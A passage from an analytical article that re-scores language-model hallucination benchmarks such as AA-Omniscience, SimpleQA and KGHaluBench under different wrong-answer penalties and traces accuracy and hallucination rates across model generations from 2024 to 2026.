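| 0 | 50.0 | 63.0 |
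| 1 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 6.4 |
| 9 | −17.5 | −106.8 |

Astra leads Argon by 13 percentage points on accuracy. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, they are nearly tied. Their published Index values are 42 and 43, which differ slightly from the table because of rounding. With a penalty of three, Argon is far ahead. With a penalty of nine, both would have scored higher by declining every question.

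The break-even penalty, at which two models score the same, is one model's extra correct answers divided by its extra wrong ones. Per 100 questions, Astra gave 13 more correct answers than Argon and about 11.4 more wrong ones, so the break-even penalty is about 1.14. Because the published percentages are whole numbers, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.3, and a different sample of questions could move it by another 0.2 or so. The Index's penalty of one is very close to this break-even point.

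On the same figures, choosing Astra over Argon is roughly like accepting 24 additional answers per 100 questions, of which 13, or 53%, are right. That is worthwhile for someone with a confidence threshold of 50%, who would act on an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, but not for someone who wants 75%. These are net differences, so Argon may have been right on some questions that Astra got wrong.

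Re-scoring also assumes that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. The test's instructions don't state a penalty, and models might decline to answer more often if they did, although the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested with stated penalties hardly did so.

### A low hallucination rate without more reliable answers

In the launch results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 at high effort, but the two models were correct about equally often when they answered. The figures below are derived from those that Jackson and colleagues published. The last row excludes partly correct answers.

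| Per 100 questions | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16 | 39 |
| Wrong | 22 | 49 |
| Declined or partly right | 62 | 12 |
| Hallucination rate | 22 of 84 (26%) | 49 of 61 (81%) |
| Right when answering | 16 of 38 (42%) | 39 of 88 (44%) |

Haiku usually declined the questions it didn't get right, while GPT-5 usually gave a wrong answer. But when the models did answer, they were about equally reliable, and neither was very reliable. Haiku could answer far fewer questions correctly, so it had to decline most of the questions to match GPT-5's accuracy on attempted questions.

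Counting partly correct answers as attempts doesn't separate the two models much either. Haiku attempted 42% of the questions, so it was fully right on 38% of its attempts. For GPT-5, the figure must be between 39% and 44%.

With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Haiku scores about four points higher than GPT-5. GPT-5 gave 23 more correct answers and 27 to 28 more wrong ones, so the two models would tie at a penalty of 0.83. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues consider for a future version, GPT-5 would lead 14 to 5.

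That smaller penalty would also lower the rank of a model that declined every question, which would have placed fourth of 36 at launch. At half a point, any model that is right on more than a third of its answers scores above zero. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question and gets half of them right, which would score 25 instead of 0. If the penalty had been raised from one point to about 1.2, even Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36 correct answers and 31 wrong ones per 100 questions, would have fallen below zero, and a model that declined every question would have come first.

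### Which model leads on each measure

On each of the dates below, three different models led on accuracy, hallucination rate and the Index.

| Date and test version | Accuracy | Accuracy when answering | Lowest hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, v1 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, ≈ 54% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| April 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5, 57% | – | Grok 4.20, 17% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 |
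| September 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | – | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| Early November 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, ≈ 96% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

The 2026 leaders come from Artificial Analysis' April, September and November leaderboards. The values for accuracy when answering are calculations that leave out partly correct answers. A dash means the published figures don't identify the leader. For early November 2026, they identify Carbon, which was right on about 93% of its answers. Every model except Carbon and Argon had a hallucination rate of at least 14% and an accuracy of at most 68%, so none of them could have been right on more than 94% of its answers.

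The same model sometimes leads on both accuracy and the Index. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on both, with 65% accuracy and an Index score of 43.

Comparing the measures can also expose errors. In March 2026, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed two older models, Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus, with hallucination rates of 0%. A model that never answers wrongly has an Index equal to its accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% at launch, and an Index of 36 would have put it ahead of the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 33. But Claude 4.1 Opus wasn't in the top three, so its 0% was almost certainly a mistake or a missing value.

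### The leading models of late 2026 at five penalties

Artificial Analysis and its leaderboard give enough figures to re-score four of the leading models on version 1.1 of the test. All four ran at their highest effort settings.

| Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 57 | 56 | 47 |
| 1 | 46 | 48 | 53 | 46 |
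| 3 | 2 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −130 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.6, Carbon leads from there to about four, and Argon leads above that. Because of rounding, Argon could overtake Carbon at a penalty anywhere from three to five. Rounding is also why Carbon's published Index is 54, not 53.

With a penalty of half a point per wrong answer, Carbon no longer has a clear lead and the top three models are practically tied. Claude Opus 5.5, second on the Index, may not lead at any penalty, because it catches up with Claude Fable 5.1 at almost the same penalty at which Carbon overtakes both.

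A model scores above zero if its ratio of correct to wrong answers is larger than the penalty for a wrong answer. That ratio is about 3 for Claude Fable 5.1, 4 for Claude Opus 5.5, 13 for Carbon and 23 for Argon. Needing to be 90% sure of an answer corresponds to a penalty of nine. At that penalty, the two Gemini models, Carbon and Argon, are on average better than no answers at all, and the two Claude models are worse. This holds only for questions as hard as the ones on this test.

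### Orderings that don't depend on the penalty

A model that gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than another scores higher at every penalty. No model in the table above has this advantage over another, because the more accurate model in each pair also gives more wrong answers.

- GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it more accurate, and it gave about half as many wrong answers.
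- Grok 4 beats GPT-5 at high effort. Both had an accuracy of 39% at launch, with Grok 4 listed first in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, and Grok 4 gave about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.
- Claude Fable 5 probably beats Claude Opus 5. In August 2026 it had about four more correct answers per 100 questions and two fewer wrong ones, but rounding alone could account for the difference in wrong answers.
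- GPT-6.2 Astra very likely beats Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis placed it behind only Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so it presumably got at least 68% right. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it then gave at most 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Claude Fable 5.1's 22.

For some other pairs, the more accurate model leads only if the penalty for wrong answers is close to zero. The table includes two comparisons on SimpleQA, based on OpenAI's published results.

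| More accurate model | Model with fewer wrong answers | Test | Extra correct per 100 | Extra wrong per 100 | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 2 | 49 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience v1 | 1 | 18 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience v1 | 2 | 15 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4 | Claude 4.1 Opus | AA-Omniscience v1 | 3 | 8 | 0.4 |
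| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SimpleQA | 9 | 25 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Claude 4.5 Haiku | AA-Omniscience v1 | 23 | 28 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | AA-Omniscience v1 | 13 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 10 | 3 | 3.9 |

Ranking by accuracy is hard to defend in the first three rows. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one fewer right answer than Gemini 3 Pro but 18 fewer wrong answers, so anyone who minds wrong answers even slightly should prefer it. The last three rows show trade-offs, so a reader has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers before choosing between the models.

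### What the Intelligence Index rewards

Most people who follow these rankings see the overall Intelligence Index, not the Omniscience Index. Artificial Analysis announced that AA-Omniscience would count for 15% of the overall score starting with version 5 (October 2026), with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. In June, the weights were 8% and 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so accuracy already counted twice as much.

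If the firm enters both parts as plain percentages, as its methodology suggests, the four models from version 1.1 earn these points towards the overall score.

| Model | From accuracy (maximum 10) | From avoiding hallucination (maximum 5) | Total | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 5.8 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 48 |
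| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 46 |

The hallucination rate affects this ranking more than accuracy does, despite its smaller weight, because it varies more across the four models. Accuracy ranges from 48% to 68%, while hallucination rates range from 4% to 69%. The most accurate model earns the fewest points, and Argon moves ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

The penalty for wrong answers may have decided first place in late October, when Carbon took the lead with an overall score of 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. If accuracy alone had counted for the full 15%, Carbon would have lost about 1.6 points and Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained about 0.8, probably enough to put Claude Opus 5.5 first.

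A model with a high hallucination rate can still rank near the top, because the other tests make up 85% of the overall score. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in November with a rate of 59%. Its overall score would have been about 2.4 points higher with Carbon's rate of 11%.

The formula also has some odd effects. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of the 15 points, since its hallucination rate would be zero. A model can also lose points by learning something. This can happen to a model with 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions per 100 questions, which is close to Claude Fable 5.1's record.

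| Change per 100 questions | Omniscience Index | Points towards the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 8.4 |
| Five wrong answers become abstentions | 51 | 9.1 |
| Five wrong answers become correct | 56 | 9.2 |
| Five abstentions become correct | 51 | 8.2 |

In the last row, the model gives five more correct answers and the same number of wrong ones, yet its contribution to the overall score falls. The 22 wrong answers are now divided by 27 questions instead of 32, so the hallucination rate rises from 69% to 81%, which lowers the score more than the gain in accuracy raises it. The score falls in this way when the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions that the model didn't get right. Few models meet that condition now, but more will as accuracy rises, unless they also guess less.

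## Hallucination rates from 2023 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the best models answered far more closed-book questions correctly, and most of them also gave fewer wrong answers. Hallucination rates went up and down. No single test covers the whole period under constant conditions, so the evidence comes from SimpleQA for 2024 and 2025 and from AA-Omniscience for late 2025 onwards.

Neither series includes a model released in 2023. SimpleQA came out in October 2024, and the oldest models Wei and colleagues tested were Anthropic's Claude 3 models from early 2024. They used GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, only to help choose the questions. Question writers checked model responses for errors when picking questions, and most of those responses came from GPT-4, so a SimpleQA score would make GPT-4 look worse than it was.

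### SimpleQA in 2024 and 2025

The first four rows below come from Wei and colleagues and the rest from OpenAI's system cards. The hallucination rates are calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Published | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | October 2024 | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 51% |
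| GPT-4o | October 2024 | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% |
| o1-preview | October 2024 | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 84% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-thinking | August 2025 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |

GPT-5-thinking gave about 21 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-4o, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. The August 2025 system card allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI retested GPT-4o for it. In that comparison, GPT-5-thinking gave 11 more correct answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, and declined only one more.

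In October 2024, OpenAI noted that its reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and suggested that the o1 models might use their reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. The gap was largest between the small models, with o1-mini declining 28.5% of questions and GPT-4o-mini 0.9%. But o3, also a reasoning model, declined almost no questions six months later, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

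Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about five more correct answers per 100 questions than Claude 3 Opus and slightly fewer wrong ones. Its hallucination rate was still higher, because the denominator excludes correct answers and was therefore smaller. The same thing happens repeatedly in the later series.

### Why the two series don't join up

SimpleQA can't extend this record into late 2026, because OpenAI has dropped it and Epoch AI asks models for a best guess when running it. Artificial Analysis has also run AA-Omniscience on models released before the benchmark's launch. Five models appear in both series. The AA-Omniscience figures are from Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 leaderboard.

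| Model | SimpleQA: wrong-answer share | SimpleQA: hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience: wrong-answer share | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20% | 21% | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 98% | 45% | 59% |
| o1 | 44% | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| o3 | 51% | 100% | 54% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 89% | 49% | 82% |

The two tests show the same direction of change from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5, but opposite changes over the longer period from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5 (mid-2025). GPT-4o guessed more readily than GPT-5 on SimpleQA and less readily on AA-Omniscience.

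The instructions may be part of the reason. AA-Omniscience invites models to decline, and GPT-4o may have responded to this more strongly than its successors did. The invitation can't explain why Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of SimpleQA questions but at most 18% of those on AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience's demand for a bare answer may have made Claude 3 Haiku less likely to decline, but nobody has tested this.

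A model's name can also cover several versions. The table shows the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The November 2024 version had a hallucination rate of 38% on AA-Omniscience, 21 points lower than the August version, and an accuracy of 20%, down from 24%.

### Successive models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

All figures below are for the first version of AA-Omniscience. The wrong-answer shares and the values marked ≈ are calculated. The rows up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from the March 2026 leaderboard, except those for Claude 4.1 Opus, which come from Jackson and colleagues' launch results. The remaining rows come from the firm's later leaderboards and articles, except the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.7.

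| Developer | Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 87% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50% | 7.5% | 15% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 32% | 51% |
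| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 45% | 80% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | ≈ 86% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | ≈ 59% | 38% | 92% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46% | 33% | 61% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | ≈ 46% | 20% | 36% |
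| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | 24% | ≈ 62% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65% | 22% | ≈ 63% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 73% |

Google's models first answered more questions correctly, then guessed less often. Gemini 3 Pro gave 17 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 fewer wrong ones. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Artificial Analysis took the jump in accuracy as a sign of the model's large size and found that it was still about as likely to guess when it lacked an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released by early March 2026, gave nearly as many correct answers and 18 fewer wrong ones, so it probably declined mainly questions that Gemini 3 Pro had been getting wrong.

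Gemini 4 Argon was more cautious than Gemini 3.1 Pro but less accurate. Artificial Analysis found that its accuracy was five points lower and that it gave about 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon therefore scores higher than its predecessor if scoring deducts more than about a third of a point for each wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon later regained the lost accuracy while staying almost as cautious as Argon.

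OpenAI's record is much less steady. GPT-5.1 gave about a third fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, and three fewer correct answers per 100 questions, but GPT-5.2 reversed most of the reduction in wrong answers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered many more questions correctly but still got 37 or 38 in 100 wrong. The large improvement that Artificial Analysis measured came only with GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar hallucination rate, 54%, so the improvement wasn't limited to OpenAI's most expensive model.

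From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 the hallucination rate rose from 51% to 86%, which looks like a collapse in reliability. Yet per 100 questions GPT-5.5 gave 19 more correct answers and only about five more wrong ones, so it scores higher unless a wrong answer costs roughly four points or more. (The Decoder gives GPT-5.1 a rate of 81%, but that was GPT-5's rate at launch.)

GPT-6.2 Astra also guessed more often than its predecessor when it lacked the answer. Its hallucination rate on version 1.1 was 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra. But it was probably more accurate too, and it gave at most about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-6 Astra must have given at least about 17, because it wasn't among the top three for accuracy on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard of early November, where third place scored 66%. The number of wrong answers could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

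At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 added ten points of accuracy with almost no change in wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 then reduced the wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 an Index of 26 in April 2026. Its hallucination rate of 36% comes second-hand from a bb.lv news report, *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), but the report's rates for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agree with Artificial Analysis' own data.

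Anthropic's hallucination rate went back up to about 62% with Claude Opus 5. The model gave about 15 more correct answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.7 and only about four more wrong ones, so it was still the better source of facts for most purposes. But Anthropic had lost its lead in avoiding errors. Claude 4.1 Opus had given far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Fable 5.1 gave more than GPT-6 Astra and three times as many as Gemini 4 Argon.

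### Three trends that came apart

The table shows the three measures separately for the most accurate model at each date. The figures are again from version 1, and the last two rows use the leaderboards that Jackson and colleagues published in August and September.

| Date | Most accurate model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
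| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

Accuracy rose at every step. The share of wrong answers barely changed until the summer of 2026, then fell by more than a third. The last model gave 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the first, but its hallucination rate was higher. Over roughly the same ten months, the highest Index score rose from 4.8 to 44, which Jackson and colleagues recorded for GPT-6 Astra at high effort.

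Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reduced their wrong answers by different routes.

| Change per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | +22 | −30 | +8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | +11 | −46 | +35 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1 | +31 | −7 | −24 |

Most of OpenAI's reduction in wrong answers coincided with an increase in correct ones, while Google's came mainly from declining to answer more often. Anthropic's newer model answers many more questions correctly than its older one and declines far less often, so its hallucination rate rose even though it gave fewer wrong answers. These are net changes in totals, so they don't show how the response to any particular question changed.

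### How far the comparisons over time can be trusted

The choice of effort setting can reverse a trend. With reasoning off, the hallucination rate fell from 90% for GPT-5.1 to 61% for GPT-5.2. At each model's highest setting on the March leaderboard, it rose from 51% to 80%. The table of successive models uses the second pair of figures, so it shows an increase. The settings in the table also change from "high" to "xhigh" to "max" over the year as OpenAI added new ones, so some of the later gains in accuracy could come from models working longer on each question.

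The first version of AA-Omniscience seems to have changed slightly too. The Decoder reported an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro at its release, but by March 2026 the leaderboard listed 56% and 91%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) both rose from 39% to 41%. Repeated runs normally differ by much less, so the firm may have corrected some reference answers, or the developers may have updated the models. A difference of two or three points between a launch figure and a later one is therefore weak evidence of progress. These changes could slightly exaggerate Anthropic's gains in the table, where only Claude 4.1 Opus has launch figures.

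The break between versions 1 and 1.1 is much larger, because Artificial Analysis changed the grader as well as the questions, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A new grader could class some replies differently, for example as partly correct instead of wrong, which is another possible reason for the drop in Argon's hallucination rate between the two versions.

Models may also have learned some of the questions. OpenAI published all of SimpleQA with its answers in October 2024, so any model trained since then could have learned from them, and there is no good way to tell how much of the rise from o1 to GPT-5 this explains. The possible effect on AA-Omniscience is limited because Artificial Analysis released only 600 of the 6,000 questions. A model that would otherwise get half of them right could reach at most 55% by memorising every public one. A gain of that size could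 distort a close comparison but is far too small to explain a rise from 39% to 67%. The choice of questions can also create apparent progress, particularly when a test is built around the errors of earlier models.

Older models are also at a disadvantage on AA-Omniscience because its questions favour recent facts. A model trained on data up to 2023 would miss anything from 2024 or later, so the low accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku may partly reflect their age. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, required every SimpleQA question to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with different training dates could be compared fairly.

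### Did other developers improve too?

Nearly every developer's models became more accurate, but only some of them guessed less. The March 2026 leaderboard has pairs of models from seven other companies:

| Developer | Models | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z AI | GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | 29% → 27% | 64% → 25% | 90% → 34% |
| xAI | Grok 3 → Grok 4 | 28% → 41% | 61% → 38% | 85% → 64% |
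| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking → Kimi K2.5 | 30% → 34% | 50% → 42% | 72% → 65% |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025) → V3.2 | 31% → 33% | 62% → 54% | 90% → 82% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Max Thinking → Qwen3.5 397B | 30% → 31% | 64% → 61% | 92% → 89% |
| MiniMax | M2.1 → M2.5 | 20% → 26% | 53% → 66% | 67% → 89% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 → Mistral Large 3 | 20% → 24% | 54% → 64% | 68% → 84% |

The most abrupt change was between Z AI's GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. Per 100 questions, GLM-5 gave two fewer correct answers and 39 fewer wrong ones, most likely because it declined to answer far more often. Such a change can be temporary. MiniMax's hallucination rate fell from 88% for M2 to 67% for M2.1, then rose to 89% for M2.5. Mistral's newer model answered more questions correctly than its predecessor but also gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions.

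Some companies outside the three largest then reached lower rates. By April 2026 the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. The wrong-answer share can't exceed the hallucination rate, so this model gave at most 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, less than half as many as Grok 4. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had a rate of 25%. Cohere's Command A had a rate of 76% in March, and its successor, Command A+, had a rate of 14% by August. The leaderboard firm's written summaries don't give the accuracy of these newer models, so it isn't clear how many correct answers they gave up for lower hallucination rates.

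The evidence is weaker for three other models from the first half of 2026. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) gives hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 28% for GLM-5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, which it attributes to Artificial Analysis. It also gives a rate of 48% for Claude Fable 5 without naming the effort setting, well below the roughly 63% implied by the August leaderboard. If the other figures are right, Claude Opus 4.8 had about the same hallucination rate as Opus 4.7, and the rate for Z AI's models stayed low while the rate for DeepSeek's rose.

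## Whether models that know more guess less

The most accurate models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than those of a year earlier. This drop alone does not show that models get better at admitting ignorance as they learn more, because a model that knows more can give fewer wrong answers even if it guesses as readily as before when it does not know the answer.

### Fewer wrong answers without less guessing

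Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 80% of the questions it can't get right and declines the rest. Its developer then trains it on more facts, and its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%.

| Per 100 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 48 | 32 |
| Declined | 12 | 8 |
| Hallucination rate | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

Wrong answers fall by a third because there are fewer questions the model doesn't know the answer to. When it answers, it is right 65% of the time instead of 45%, so its users would correctly find it more reliable. But it still guesses four times out of five when it doesn't know, and it declines less often overall.

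A gain in knowledge can even hide an increase in guessing. If the improved model never declined to answer, it would give 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, fewer than the original model's 48. Something similar happened between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Size, accuracy and guessing on AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues compared results with model size, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They could do this only for open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose sizes are public. Larger models were clearly more accurate, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Two fairly small Nvidia models, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, had a higher Omniscience Index than some models of similar or larger size.

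Later results also include small models that rarely guess. On Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 leaderboard, G9v3-3B (12%) and G9v3-39A5B (13%) had the lowest hallucination rates after MiniCPM5-1B. Judging by their names, the larger G9v3 model has 13 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but they guessed about equally often.

The results published in 2026 also allow a rough calculation of how accuracy and guessing are related. The correlations below cover 15 models released that year, each at the highest effort setting listed for the first version of the test:

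- Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon
- OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra
- Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1
- Chinese developers: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 397B and MiniMax M2.5

A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line, −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

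| Correlation of accuracy with | All 15 models | The 11 from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | −0.58 | −0.01 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Across all 15 models, the more accurate ones tended to give fewer wrong answers, but accuracy was practically unrelated to the hallucination rate. Among the 11 models from the three largest developers, the more accurate ones guessed more often when they lacked the answer. This offset their extra knowledge, so they gave no fewer wrong answers.

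These figures are imprecise. With 15 models, a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 could produce a result of 0.03, and 0.50 among 11 models could be due to chance. The measures also distort the results. A model with 67% accuracy can't get more than 33% of the questions wrong, which helps to produce the negative correlation in the first row. Lucky guesses count as correct, so guessing raises accuracy a little and pushes up the correlation in the second row. The calculation therefore provides no evidence that knowledgeable models guess less, though it doesn't rule out a modest tendency to do so.

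Version 1.1 has too few published results for a useful correlation. In the results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and the highest hallucination rate, followed on both measures by Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Because both Anthropic models rank above both Google models, this could just as well be a difference between the companies as an effect of knowledge.

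### Equal knowledge, different guessing

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison, between models that know about the same amount. Researchers from Newcastle University and the software company Sage tested 25 models on 1,500 questions each. For each question, their program picks an entity, such as a person, business or painting, at random from the public database Wikidata. It then asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, for example, the three facts were his occupation, place of birth and children.

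An automatic filter compares the reply with a description of the entity and classes it as matching, hallucinated or declined. A matching reply then goes through a check of the three facts. The filter agreed with human judgement 79% of the time and the fact check did so 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B matched the same share of entities:

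| Per 100 questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the entity | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Hallucinated | 30.0 | 58.7 |
| Declined | 31.2 | 2.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 49% | 96% |

The last row uses the AA-Omniscience definition, which is hallucinated replies as a share of all replies that didn't match. Robertson and colleagues divide by attempted replies instead, which gives 44% and 60%. Both models also got about half of the requested details wrong when they had the right entity, so their knowledge seems to have been about equal in depth as well as breadth. Gemma gave nearly twice as many hallucinated replies because it almost never declined.

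Three models declined about half the questions: gpt-oss-20B (55.9%), GPT-5-mini (49.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49.4%). Robertson and colleagues warn that declining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness. When the models did attempt an overview, GPT-5-mini hallucinated 8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 13%, and gpt-oss-20B 50%, even though it declined the most. It evidently lacked much of the knowledge it needed and often attempted an overview anyway.

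The benchmark's accuracy score is a poor measure of knowledge because a model gets one point out of three for declining to answer. A model that declined every question would get a third of the points, which is higher than the difficulty-adjusted scores of six of the 25 models. The share of entities a model matched is a better measure, though it understates the knowledge of a cautious model that declines some questions it could have answered.

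### Are the remaining gaps harder to notice?

Models with more knowledge might still guess a lot because their remaining gaps are harder to notice. A weak model may never have encountered a person's name, so it can decline to answer with some confidence. A strong model may have learned a lot about the person's career but not their birthplace, and can easily produce a plausible town. Kalai and colleagues' Māori example illustrates the same idea.

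Learning the answers to questions it used to decline could raise a model's hallucination rate, even if it handles the remaining questions as before. A model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a rate of 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 30 of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly. The rate rises to 67% (30 of 45) if the model learns the answers to 15 questions it used to decline, but falls to 33% (15 of 45) if it learns 15 answers it used to get wrong.

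Robertson and colleagues found some indirect support for this explanation. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters hallucinated overviews in 55% of attempts, compared with 12% for the larger proprietary models. Errors in the requested details fell much less, from about 52% to 27%. Replies with two or three wrong facts fell from 53% to 19%, but about 40% of the stronger models' replies still had exactly one. Strong models usually have knowledge of the subject, so most of their remaining gaps are in its details.

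The models may still have detected those gaps. The fact check counts a missing detail as an error, so a model that leaves out a birthplace because it is uncertain scores no better than one that invents a birthplace. The prompt also requires all three details, which may encourage guessing.

If knowing more by itself made it harder for a model to notice gaps in its knowledge, larger models should usually have higher hallucination rates than smaller ones from the same developer. The next table tests this with seven pairs of models from KGHaluBench. The first and last columns of figures are calculated from the published rates. Developers don't publish the sizes of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in the table, so these models are ordered by their position in each company's product range.

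| Smaller → larger model | Matched the entity | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → 405B | 39% → 55% | 31% → 38% | 49% → 15% |
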